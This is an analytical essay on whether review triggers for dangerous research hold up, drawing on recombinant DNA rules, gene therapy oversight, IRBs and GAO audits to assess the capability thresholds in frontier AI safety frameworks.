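# Do review triggers for dangerous research hold? The historical record and what it means for frontier AI

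## What is a review trigger, and how would we know that one held?

A review trigger is a stated condition that requires research to be reviewed before it may continue. The condition can be a name on a list, a number, or a judgement about what an experiment is likely to produce. The trigger is part of a review-before-proceeding regime, in which somebody notices that a project meets the condition, somebody reviews the project, and somebody has some power to stop it. Governments, funders and universities have run such regimes for decades for recombinant DNA, studies on human subjects, dangerous pathogens and exports of sensitive technology.

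AI developers have more recently adopted the same device. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Its capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a given step if a model reaches the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers. Nine of them set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's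 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But the first framework dates only from September 2023, so evidence of how such promises fare over ten or thirty years has to come from the older regimes.

### The six parts of a regime

A regime comes apart into six pieces, and any one of them can fail while the others work.

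Since 2017 the US health department has used a process called P3CO review for funding proposals on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. A proposal triggers review if the research is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. The US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the policy gives funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Two careful officials could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal needs review.

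Someone then has to apply the trigger. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. GAO's *High-Risk Research* describes how US policy on DURC gives this job to the researchers. This is self-identification, in which the person or body whose work would go to review decides whether the condition applies. Researchers know their own experiments best, but they also bear the delay if they decide that it does.

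Reviewers differ in how closely they are tied to the research they review. An institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins, can belong to the university running the study or be an independent board, sometimes one owned by private investors.

Reviewers' powers vary just as much. In P3CO review, the departmental group makes a recommendation that the funding agency may decline to follow.

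Exceptions remove some work from review even though it resembles work that is reviewed. The P3CO policy, for example, excludes pathogen surveillance and vaccine production, including making virus strains that replicate quickly. Such exceptions can be sensible, but their effect depends on who decides which projects qualify.

The record shows afterwards what came in, who looked at it, what they decided and why. It is easy to neglect. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* examined the warnings and restrictions that the US Food and Drug Administration issued to IRBs after inspections from 2010 to 2021, and found that the most common faults were inadequate minutes and a lack of written procedures.

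### Three ways to fail

Trigger erosion occurs when redefinition, exemption or reinterpretation makes a trigger catch less, without evidence that the risk has fallen. If regulators loosen a rule because a decade of experiments turned up no harm, that isn't erosion, and the rule has worked as it should.

Erosion can happen through a small change in wording. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research once gave a doubling of the pace as its example. A later version dropped the figure, and the company's announcement described capability levels as "sharpened". This case comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Where developers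 had published an account of the revision, a reader could not have identified 64% of the material changes from it on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. These figures measure weakening, which is broader than erosion, because they cover every kind of commitment and Zhu did not ask whether new evidence justified each change. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded independently. Even with these limits, the trend toward weaker commitments is clear enough.

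Rubber-stamping is review that does not change what anyone does. A high approval rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, although critics usually rely on it.

Opacity means that outsiders cannot learn who the reviewers were, what they looked at, or what came of the review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the US health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, and with what safeguards, but does not report this more widely. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that AI developers often rely on internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. An opaque regime may still hold, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does, and insiders have less reason to worry about erosion or rubber-stamping.

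### Four tests

To say that a trigger held is to make four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The trigger fired on the cases its drafters had in mind. To check this, somebody has to search the work that nobody flagged. Vague wording can defeat the test before it starts: Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the developer had kept them.
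2. The work waited. Two dates settle the matter, the day the review ended and the day the work began. This is the cheapest of the tests, provided that somebody wrote the dates down.
3. Review could change the outcome, and sometimes did. The reviewer needs the power on paper, and there must be cases in which a project stopped, shrank or took on new safeguards because of the review. A power that no reviewer has used for years might be a strong deterrent or a dead letter.
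4. The trigger moved only when the evidence did. Here one needs the dated versions of the rule and the reasons for each change. Without change logs, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an outsider cannot tell adaptation from weakening.

A regime has to pass all four. Strict reviewers are of little use if nobody submits work to them, and a well-defined trigger achieves nothing if the experiment is over before the committee meets.

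### Why an approval rate proves nothing

The number that regimes publish most often is the share of applications that reviewers approve. We can infer little from it, as an example shows. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 projects in a year, of which 20 are dangerous.

In Regime A, the trigger flags 15 of the 20 dangerous projects, along with 45 harmless ones. Reviewers stop 12 of the dangerous projects and approve the other 48 flagged projects. They therefore approve 80% of the projects they review and stop 60% of all the dangerous ones.

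Regime B has a much narrower trigger. It catches two projects, both dangerous, and the reviewers refuse both. They are not rubber-stamping, but the other 18 dangerous projects go ahead without review, so Regime B stops only 10% of the dangerous projects.

In Regime C, the reviewers approve every project that reaches them. But the regime still prevents 16 of the 20 dangerous projects (80%) from going ahead in their original form, because researchers who expected a refusal dropped or redesigned them before review.

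Regime D is a true rubber stamp. Its trigger catches the same 60 projects as Regime A's, and its reviewers approve them all. Nobody changes any plans, because everyone knows that every project will be approved.

| Regime | Approval rate | Share of dangerous projects flagged | Share of those stopped | Share deterred | Share of danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
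| B | 0% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| C | 100% | at most 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

B's reviewers refuse most often, followed by A's and then C's, but C stops the most danger and B the least of the three. C and D have the same approval rate, even though C is the best regime and D is the worst.

The general formula is:

share of danger stopped = (share flagged × share of those stopped) + share deterred

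The share flagged and the share deterred are both fractions of all 20 dangerous projects, including those abandoned early. For Regime A, this gives 0.75 × 0.80 + 0 = 0.60.

Of the three terms on the right, the share of flagged projects that reviewers stop is usually the easiest to observe, because refusals and amendments leave written records. However, an outsider looking at Regime A would see 12 refusals among 60 flagged projects, or 20%, while the correct figure for the formula is 12 among the 15 dangerous ones, or 80%. To calculate that figure, someone would have to redo the reviewers' job of deciding which projects were dangerous.

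The share of dangerous projects that are flagged is harder to measure, because the denominator includes dangerous projects that nobody noticed. According to GAO, P3CO reviewers had received three proposals by September 2022. That count is consistent with a trigger as narrow as Regime B's, but also with few scientists proposing such work. An audit of unflagged projects could help distinguish these explanations, but it would have to be large. Regime A leaves 940 projects unflagged, five of them dangerous. An auditor who read 100 of the 940 at random would miss all five about 57% of the time.

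Deterrence leaves almost no record, because nobody opens a file on a project that was never proposed. The best estimates come from a different field, the review of company mergers. CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023), a literature review by the UK's competition regulator, reports that companies abandon between 4% and 18% of proposed mergers because they anticipate objections, and restructure between 2% and 15%. The ranges are wide, and a regulator has an interest in finding that regulators deter. Still, the effect is clearly above zero, and a count of formal decisions would miss it entirely. Some of the deterred mergers would have been good for competition. Similarly, a regime that deters 16 dangerous projects will probably deter some harmless ones, which the formula does not take into account.

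The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests for surveillance orders. Press reports had often cited the Attorney General's annual statistics to Congress to suggest that the court approves over 99% of these requests. The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the figure covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft about a week earlier. A staff lawyer analyzes its weaknesses, the judge forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer passes that view to the government, which can then amend the application or decide not to file it. Refusals therefore mostly happen before a final application is filed, so the statistics leave them out. When the court began tracking changes, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months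 of 2013. James Boasberg, another judge who served on the court, later put the share at about one in five, as Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports.

Both figures come from the court's own judges, and Walton conceded that deciding what counts as a substantial modification "can be a judgment call". A modification rate also doesn't show whether the changes protected anybody. But the episode does establish that a reviewer can have a 99% approval rate and still often change what it approves. A record of research reviews would therefore be more useful if it included drafts, withdrawals and amendments alongside the final votes.

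### The missing counterfactual

Even if all the files were open, it would still be hard to say how much harm a regime had prevented, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Nobody learns whether a refused experiment would have gone wrong. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot find out whether that person would have turned up for trial.

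We can learn only a limited amount from the projects that go ahead, because serious accidents are rare even when the work is dangerous. If each of the 20 dangerous projects independently carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, a year with no review at all would pass without one 82% of the time. Under Regime A, which lets eight of the projects through, the figure is 92%. Regime A removes 60% of the risk, yet most years would be free of accidents with or without it. A few years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that a regime works, and one accident is weak evidence that it does not.

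Since the late 1990s, outside bodies and government inspectors have urged US agencies to find ways to measure whether IRBs protect human subjects. GAO found that the two agencies responsible had still not done so, largely because they had not settled on a method.

Partial substitutes exist. Economists have studied price-fixing in periods when governments suspended or weakened enforcement, and the studies that CMA reviews find some evidence that firms colluded more, or charged more, in those periods. In research review, the nearest equivalent is a change in the rules, such as a trigger coming into force, a funder's pause, or an exemption that takes a whole class of experiments out of review. We can compare what scientists did before and after the change. The comparison is always imperfect, because the science changes too, and regulators tend to change a rule just when opinion about the risk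 is shifting.

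## Were the recombinant DNA rules relaxed by evidence or by pressure?

The US rules on recombinant DNA went through many such changes. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy a gene they never had before. Scientists called a moratorium on some of this work in 1974. Federal rules followed, but by 1982 most of the work was exempt from them. The committee behind those rules then took on human gene therapy, where the relaxation is much harder to defend.

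### From a moratorium to graded rules

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, traces the recombinant DNA rules to a telephone call. In 1971 a graduate student of the Stanford biologist Paul Berg described a plan to splice DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. An instructor on her course feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and called Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

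Three years later Berg chaired a committee that asked other scientists to wait as well. Its letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, called on them to put off two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumor viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

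The moratorium seems to have held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, so violations could have gone unnoticed. But compliance is plausible because the request was narrow, it ran for only seven months before scientists met to replace it, and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had opened the field. The moratorium probably wouldn't have lasted much longer. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, recalled that the voluntary agreements were weakening by the spring of 1976.

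In February 1975, about 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, and recommended that laboratories match their containment to the supposed risk of each experiment. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. The full NIH Guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were binding on NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). They prohibited some experiments and, for the rest, set levels of physical containment (the design of the laboratory) and biological containment (the use of weakened bacteria and of carrier DNA that was unlikely to spread). Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

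### What moved the rules

The 1976 Guidelines had no procedure for revising them. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that they needed revision within six months but stayed almost unchanged for thirty months. After that they changed quickly. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for Congress, gives the date of each change. Many of the changes concerned *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used.

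| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments become exempt, containment falls for others, and the Guidelines gain a revision procedure |
| January 1980 | Containment falls for some K-12 work, and many K-12 researchers need to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Containment falls for further host cells, and notification rules change again |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts becomes exempt |
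| April 1982 | The Guidelines stay mandatory for NIH-funded institutions, and certain experiments still need prior review |

Real evidence supported the first of these. Molecular biologists had written the 1976 rules largely without specialists in infection, who, according to Fredrickson, better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 brought together old and new data on the bacteria. Other researchers showed that organisms exchange genes in nature anyway. Cook-Deegan also credits the first successes in gene cloning with weakening the demand for legislation, though a success in cloning insulin is evidence about benefits, not risk.

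The later steps seem to have had less evidence behind them. By Johnson's account, RAC voted for the 1981 exemption in response to a letter from representatives of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), the local bodies that review such work and handle the paperwork. The evidence of 1977 may well have justified the exemption, but the letter was a request, and Johnson mentions no new finding to support it.

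There was pressure both to tighten the rules and to loosen them. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Two cleared committee, but none reached the floor. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to halt all recombinant DNA research, and a separate lawsuit sought to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills and for looser rules. Drug companies raised their own objections to the proposed revision with NIH, and Fredrickson admitted that NIH had limited means of protecting any trade secrets they submitted to RAC.

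The timing suggests that the pressure mostly slowed the relaxation. RAC began its revision in January 1977 and published a draft that September, but the new rules did not take effect until January 1979, after two public hearings, 170 letters and a review by the health department's lawyers. If the scientists' lobbying had been decisive, the rules would probably have changed sooner. Fredrickson is not a neutral witness, since he wanted the revision and resented the delay, but the dates support his account.

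The scientists also did not get everything they asked for. In April 1981 RAC discussed a proposal by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. RAC sent it to a working group, which disagreed. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, that kept the Guidelines mandatory.

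The core of the rules has lasted. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says that every institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research must comply, and that some experiments need approval from both NIH and the institutional biosafety committee before they begin. The first it lists is the deliberate transfer of drug resistance, which was among the experiments Berg's committee wanted to stop in 1974.

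### Two breaches

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of carrier DNA called pBR322. RAC had provisionally approved pBR322 in January, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it, which he did not do until July. Cook-Deegan says the breach was inadvertent at first, because Ullrich heard of RAC's decision third-hand by telephone. But by Cook-Deegan's own chronology, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, before he confirmed on 2 March that the cloning had worked.

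After his head of department discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public learned of the breach on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*. Investigations by the university and NIH ended in "no further action". Data that arrived in May showed that pBR322 was safer than the permitted alternatives, so the breach endangered nobody. But it stayed out of the newspapers while Congress was deciding whether scientists could police themselves, and Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure might have changed the legislation.

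Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, who chaired a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. His proposal fell under both UCLA's IRB and its biosafety committee, and each at first deferred to the other. To avoid biosafety review, Cline and his colleagues promised to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan judges that this made the experiment arguably more dangerous and less likely to help anyone. A trigger based on technique encourages this sort of redesign, which avoids review without removing the risk.

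In July 1980 Cline treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy while the IRB was still considering his proposal. The IRB rejected it the day after the last treatment. He had used recombinant DNA, though he had told the patients he would not. Rumors among blood specialists reached NIH, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as chair and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain funding applications. The federal grant appeals board put the money withheld at $162,283. Cook-Deegan considers the punishment swift and fair, and it was heavier than anything that followed the San Francisco case. Both breaches became public only because a journalist reported them.

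### Gene therapy and the loss of approval power

Cline's experiments helped push RAC to review gene therapy. A working group set up in 1984 wrote more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer. RAC then discussed each proposed trial in public and recommended a decision to the NIH director. This expansion of oversight counts against any simple story of decline.

By 1995, RAC had recommended approval of 113 gene transfer trials, according to NIH's working group report *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). An expert committee advised that the trials had been reasonably safe and that RAC was duplicating the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to authorize each trial. RAC then voted to review only novel trials. In October 1997, NIH removed RAC's power to approve even those.

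RAC could still discuss a novel trial in public, and it selected about 10% of trials for this. But researchers no longer had to wait for that discussion and could enrol patients once the FDA, an IRB and an IBC had agreed. The FDA had to decide within 30 days, while RAC met four times a year, so some patients received an experimental treatment before RAC had discussed the trial.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died on 17 September 1999. Four days earlier, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had infused a gene-carrying disabled virus into the artery that supplies the liver. RAC had approved the trial in December 1995, when it could still refuse, so his death can't simply be blamed on RAC's loss of power. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* reports a vote of 12 to 1 with four abstentions. Some members objected to enrolling patients who were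 only mildly ill and to infusing the virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked them to switch back, and nobody told RAC.

The trial also had its own trigger, which should have put it on hold if liver damage exceeded a stated level. According to Steinbrook, earlier participants reached that level, but the researchers neither stopped the trial nor immediately notified the FDA. The investigators and their institutions later settled civil charges without admitting wrongdoing. The university paid $517,496, and the trial's sponsor, James Wilson, agreed not to sponsor FDA-regulated trials until 2010.

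After the death, NIH asked everyone using the same kind of virus, an adenovirus, for their safety data. The Guidelines had always required investigators to report serious adverse events to NIH immediately, whether or not the treatment had caused them. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* reports that the request turned up 691 serious events, 652 of which NIH had never seen. Investigators had therefore reported just under 6% of them. California Healthline's *Human Trials* reports that by March 2000 NIH had raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970 and found another 100 events in other gene therapy experiments.

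These counts cover events from any cause, not only harm from gene therapy. Many participants were already gravely ill, and *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.* (Patterson, 2000), NIH's testimony to the Senate, attributed most of the events to the underlying disease, other drugs or known effects such as fever. That may be right. But NIH collected every event so that someone other than the investigator could judge its cause, and in 94% of cases nobody at NIH had been able to.

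Patterson also denied that RAC's loss of power had anything to do with the failure to report, because the duty to report had never depended on that power. The working group thought the loss had led researchers to think RAC's recommendations were unimportant. Settling the disagreement would require the reporting rate from before October 1997, which neither document provides.

When the working group asked RAC's members whether they wanted their approval power back, the members cared most that RAC should review each novel trial before any patient entered it, and the group recommended this. There is some evidence that advice alone could change what researchers did. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) shows that researchers withdrew two of the nine trials due for review that March after reading RAC's comments, and said they would do more preclinical studies. But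 this was six months after Gelsinger's death, when ignoring RAC would have been unusually unwise.

Some later changes loosened oversight and others added to it. In December 2000, according to the biotechnology trade body BIO, NIH proposed to count an adverse event as serious only if it was unexpected and possibly associated with the product. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene transfer trials. In 2018 NIH proposed to remove RAC's role and the safety reporting requirements from the Guidelines, and RAC's review of individual trials ended in 2019.

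### Telling learning from erosion

Writing two years before Gelsinger died, Cook-Deegan called all this a "remarkable success" in writing rules that adapted to new knowledge. BioCentury's *Gene therapy under the gun* (2000) reports that Senator Bill Frist, who chaired the Senate's hearing on the affair, concluded in February 2000 that federal oversight of gene therapy "is failing". Both judgements are defensible because they concern different relaxations of the rules. Three questions help to tell these relaxations apart, and they apply equally well when an AI developer rewrites its own framework.

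Nobody properly specified in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rules. The 1974 letter called for "some resolution of the outstanding questions", which could mean almost anything, and the 1978 revision procedure set out how RAC should decide but not what findings would justify a change. Even so, relaxing the laboratory rules was easier to justify by evidence than relaxing the gene therapy rules, because the worry about K-12 was specific enough for an experiment to confirm or refute. In gene therapy, the evidence was mainly that little had gone wrong, but an absence of reported harm is informative only if people would have reported harm. If each serious event had the 6% chance of reaching NIH that the adenovirus figures imply, and the chances were independent, there would be a 56% chance that NIH heard about none of ten such events. Nobody has shown that reporting was this poor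 before 1995, but the people who relaxed the rules don't seem to have checked. The case for the 1997 change also relied on duplication with the FDA, which is an argument about efficiency and would have been just as strong if the trials had been dangerous.

At Asilomar, most of the people judging the evidence were scientists whose own work was at stake. By 1979 RAC had fourteen new members, six of them from outside biology. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before RAC debated it in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision. That is a reasonable arrangement, and the 17 to 3 vote suggests it was more than a formality. RAC voted for the 1995 change under similar rules, but much of what it knew about harm in the trials came from the investigators who ran them.

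The rules for laboratory work could have been tightened again, since the same procedure served for changes in either direction, and the move into gene therapy showed that NIH was willing to add review as well as remove it. In 2000 NIH could still have restored RAC's approval power, and it had reason to consider doing so because it had finally obtained the missing reports. The 2018 proposal is most worrying on this point, because ending the reviews and the reports to NIH together meant giving up the channel through which NIH had discovered its last mistake. By then there were two more decades of experience with gene therapy, and the FDA would still receive safety reports and could still halt a trial. But the law had required the FDA to keep much of what it learned confidential, which was the main reason the working group gave in 2000 for sending reports to NIH as well.

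## Do research ethics committees ever stop a study?

The United States has about 2,300 IRBs like the one that rejected Martin Cline's proposal. They can approve a study, require changes or reject it. They do stop studies, but seldom by rejecting them.

### What an IRB reviews

Congress wrote IRBs into law in the National Research Act of 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service began that study in 1932, following hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but GAO recounts that the researchers did not offer it to the men until the Associated Press reported on the study in 1972.

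The main regulation today is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and applies to research that some twenty federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them. Federal law does not require review by an institutional review board (IRB) for other research, so a private company can test a new surgical technique on patients without it.

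Within that scope, a project triggers review if it is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and involves a human subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a person becomes a subject when researchers obtain information or samples by intervening or interacting with them, or when researchers use private information or samples that identify them. If someone strips the name and address from a blood sample, research on it falls outside the rule, because the researcher can no longer "readily" tell whose it is. AI is making it easier to identify the people behind such samples. Unlike most triggers, the rule requires regulators to re-examine what counts as identifiable every four years.

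Studies that meet both parts take one of three routes.

| Route | Which studies | Who decides | Yearly re-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed types, such as anonymous surveys | Someone at the institution, with a limited IRB check for a few types | No |
| Expedited | Listed types with no more than minimal risk | One experienced board member | Usually only if the FDA regulates the study |
| Full board | Studies with more than minimal risk, and most trials of new drugs and devices | A meeting of most of the board, including a non-scientist | Yes |

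Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination.

The exemption decision matters most, because a study that counts as exempt may never reach a board. Federal guidance from 1995 advises institutions to give this decision to someone who knows the regulations well, not to the investigator. This directly addresses the problem of self-identification, but institutions don't have to follow it. When regulators drafted the latest revision of the rule, they first proposed excluding whole categories of work. Commenters asked who would decide whether an exclusion applied and how they would document that decision, as *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* describes. The regulators dropped the exclusions and widened the exemptions instead.

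### What review changes

Good figures on refusals are scarce. IRBs report to a federal registry roughly how many protocols, or study plans, they have reviewed, but even those numbers are unreliable. GAO found that one organization with eight boards had entered their combined total for each one, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did. Boards' own performance measures mostly cover volume, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance.

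One of the few broad surveys, now nearly fifty years old, found that boards rejected very few proposals but asked for changes to a large share of them, most often to the consent form. Researchers at the University of Michigan conducted it for the national commission that the 1974 Act set up.

A board makes a study less dangerous when it lowers a dose or excludes frail patients, but not when it rewrites the consent form. A rewritten form can still protect people by telling them about the danger so they can refuse to take part, but only if they understand it. Susan Morgan, who studies communication about clinical trials at the University of Miami, told the trade journalist Kusterbeck that many forms still use phrases such as "key secondary endpoints" and that boards do not consistently insist on plain language.

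The distinction was central to a dispute over a study of premature babies. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 US sites randomly assigned infants to a higher or lower blood oxygen level to see which better protected their eyesight. Both levels were within professional guidelines. The babies with less oxygen had less eye disease but died significantly more often. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for the US health department, found that the lead university's board had approved consent documents that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. OHRP objected to what the hospitals had told parents, not to the oxygen levels. It then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and had not finished by January 2023.

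Review times are better documented. A RAND study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, which GAO cites, found that full-board review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. Independent boards, which don't belong to the institution doing the research, seem to be faster. Among the few boards that gave GAO figures, two independent ones took about three weeks from submission to approval, and two affiliated with institutions took about eighteen weeks.

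### A fake device and a fake board

GAO tested IRBs in an undercover operation from January 2008 to March 2009. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how his investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the study to three independent boards.

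The first board accepted a claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of the agency's public database would have shown to be false. It asked the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, then unanimously approved the study as "probably very safe". The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the researcher's credentials.

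All three boards asked for changes, so a count of modifications would make them look equally careful, but only the second and third asked about danger. The investigators withdrew the protocol because they lacked the expertise to answer those questions. The third board had voted to reject it, but a register of final decisions might well have listed both cases as withdrawals.

The test is not enough to estimate how often boards fail. Kutz's team chose boards whose initial paperwork was less burdensome than others', which may have favored lax ones. Even if they had picked three at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If each board had a one-in-three chance of passing a bad study, and the boards decided independently, a sponsor who tried three of them would get the study approved 70% of the time.

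GAO also invented a review board, advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the health department. A real company sent the board a protocol and asked to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. The fake board could have approved the work even without registering, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates. The department also accepted the board as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. At the time, three OHRP employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. Officials said they did not check whether the submitted information was true, and that checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

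ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, of Colorado. After the operation became public, Coast agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. OHRP added a notice to its website explaining that registration is not evidence of a board's competence.

### Would another committee agree?

The best evidence on how committees judge ordinary proposals, which are harder cases than a fraudulent study, comes from the committees that review experiments on animals. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, had a second committee review 150 protocols that another committee had already considered. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and in most cases where one committee disapproved a protocol, the other approved it.

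The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because they knew nothing depended on their answer. According to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, this harshness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A relationship between the two sets of verdicts would also be hard to detect if the first committees had rejected only a handful of protocols. But the study's second result doesn't depend on comparing verdicts. Reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing in their case for using those animals.

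IRBs follow different rules and consider different harms, so these figures may not carry over to them. But both kinds of committee are small groups of mostly local people who weigh risk against the value of knowledge, and there is no obvious reason the task should be easier when the subjects are human. If it isn't easier, whether a borderline study is refused may depend as much on the committee as on the study.

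### Who inspects the boards

The government could find weak boards by inspecting them, but it inspects few. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year. OHRP completed about seven a year, and it aims for three or four routine inspections annually. At four a year, it would need about 400 years to visit each of the 1,641 organizations whose boards it oversees.

The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The two figures use different standards, and OHRP's comes from only 29 inspections, but OHRP's inspections are also more thorough, which probably explains part of the gap. FDA inspectors read up to three protocols, while OHRP sends eight to ten people, who review 30 to 50 studies and sit in on board meetings. Penalties were rare. Over the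 twelve years, the FDA made eight boards stop or restrict some of their work, and OHRP imposed no restrictions.

In 2025, OHRP shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. It also lost its director, Molly Klote, who had been arranging a study of problems in the 2018 version of the Common Rule (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*).

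### Whose research is it?

Review boards cannot stop studies that never reach them. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to test whether this would change the mood of their own posts. It did, very slightly. The users did not know about the experiment. The results appeared in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University.

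Cornell's IRB decided that the study did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. If the researchers had altered the feeds themselves, they would have been intervening with human subjects. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Both positions were defensible, and together they meant that no IRB reviewed the experiment before it ran.

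An IRB might well have approved the Facebook study. A board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects and the study would be impracticable without it. But people who did not work for Facebook would have made the decision, and they could have asked for safeguards, such as telling users afterwards.

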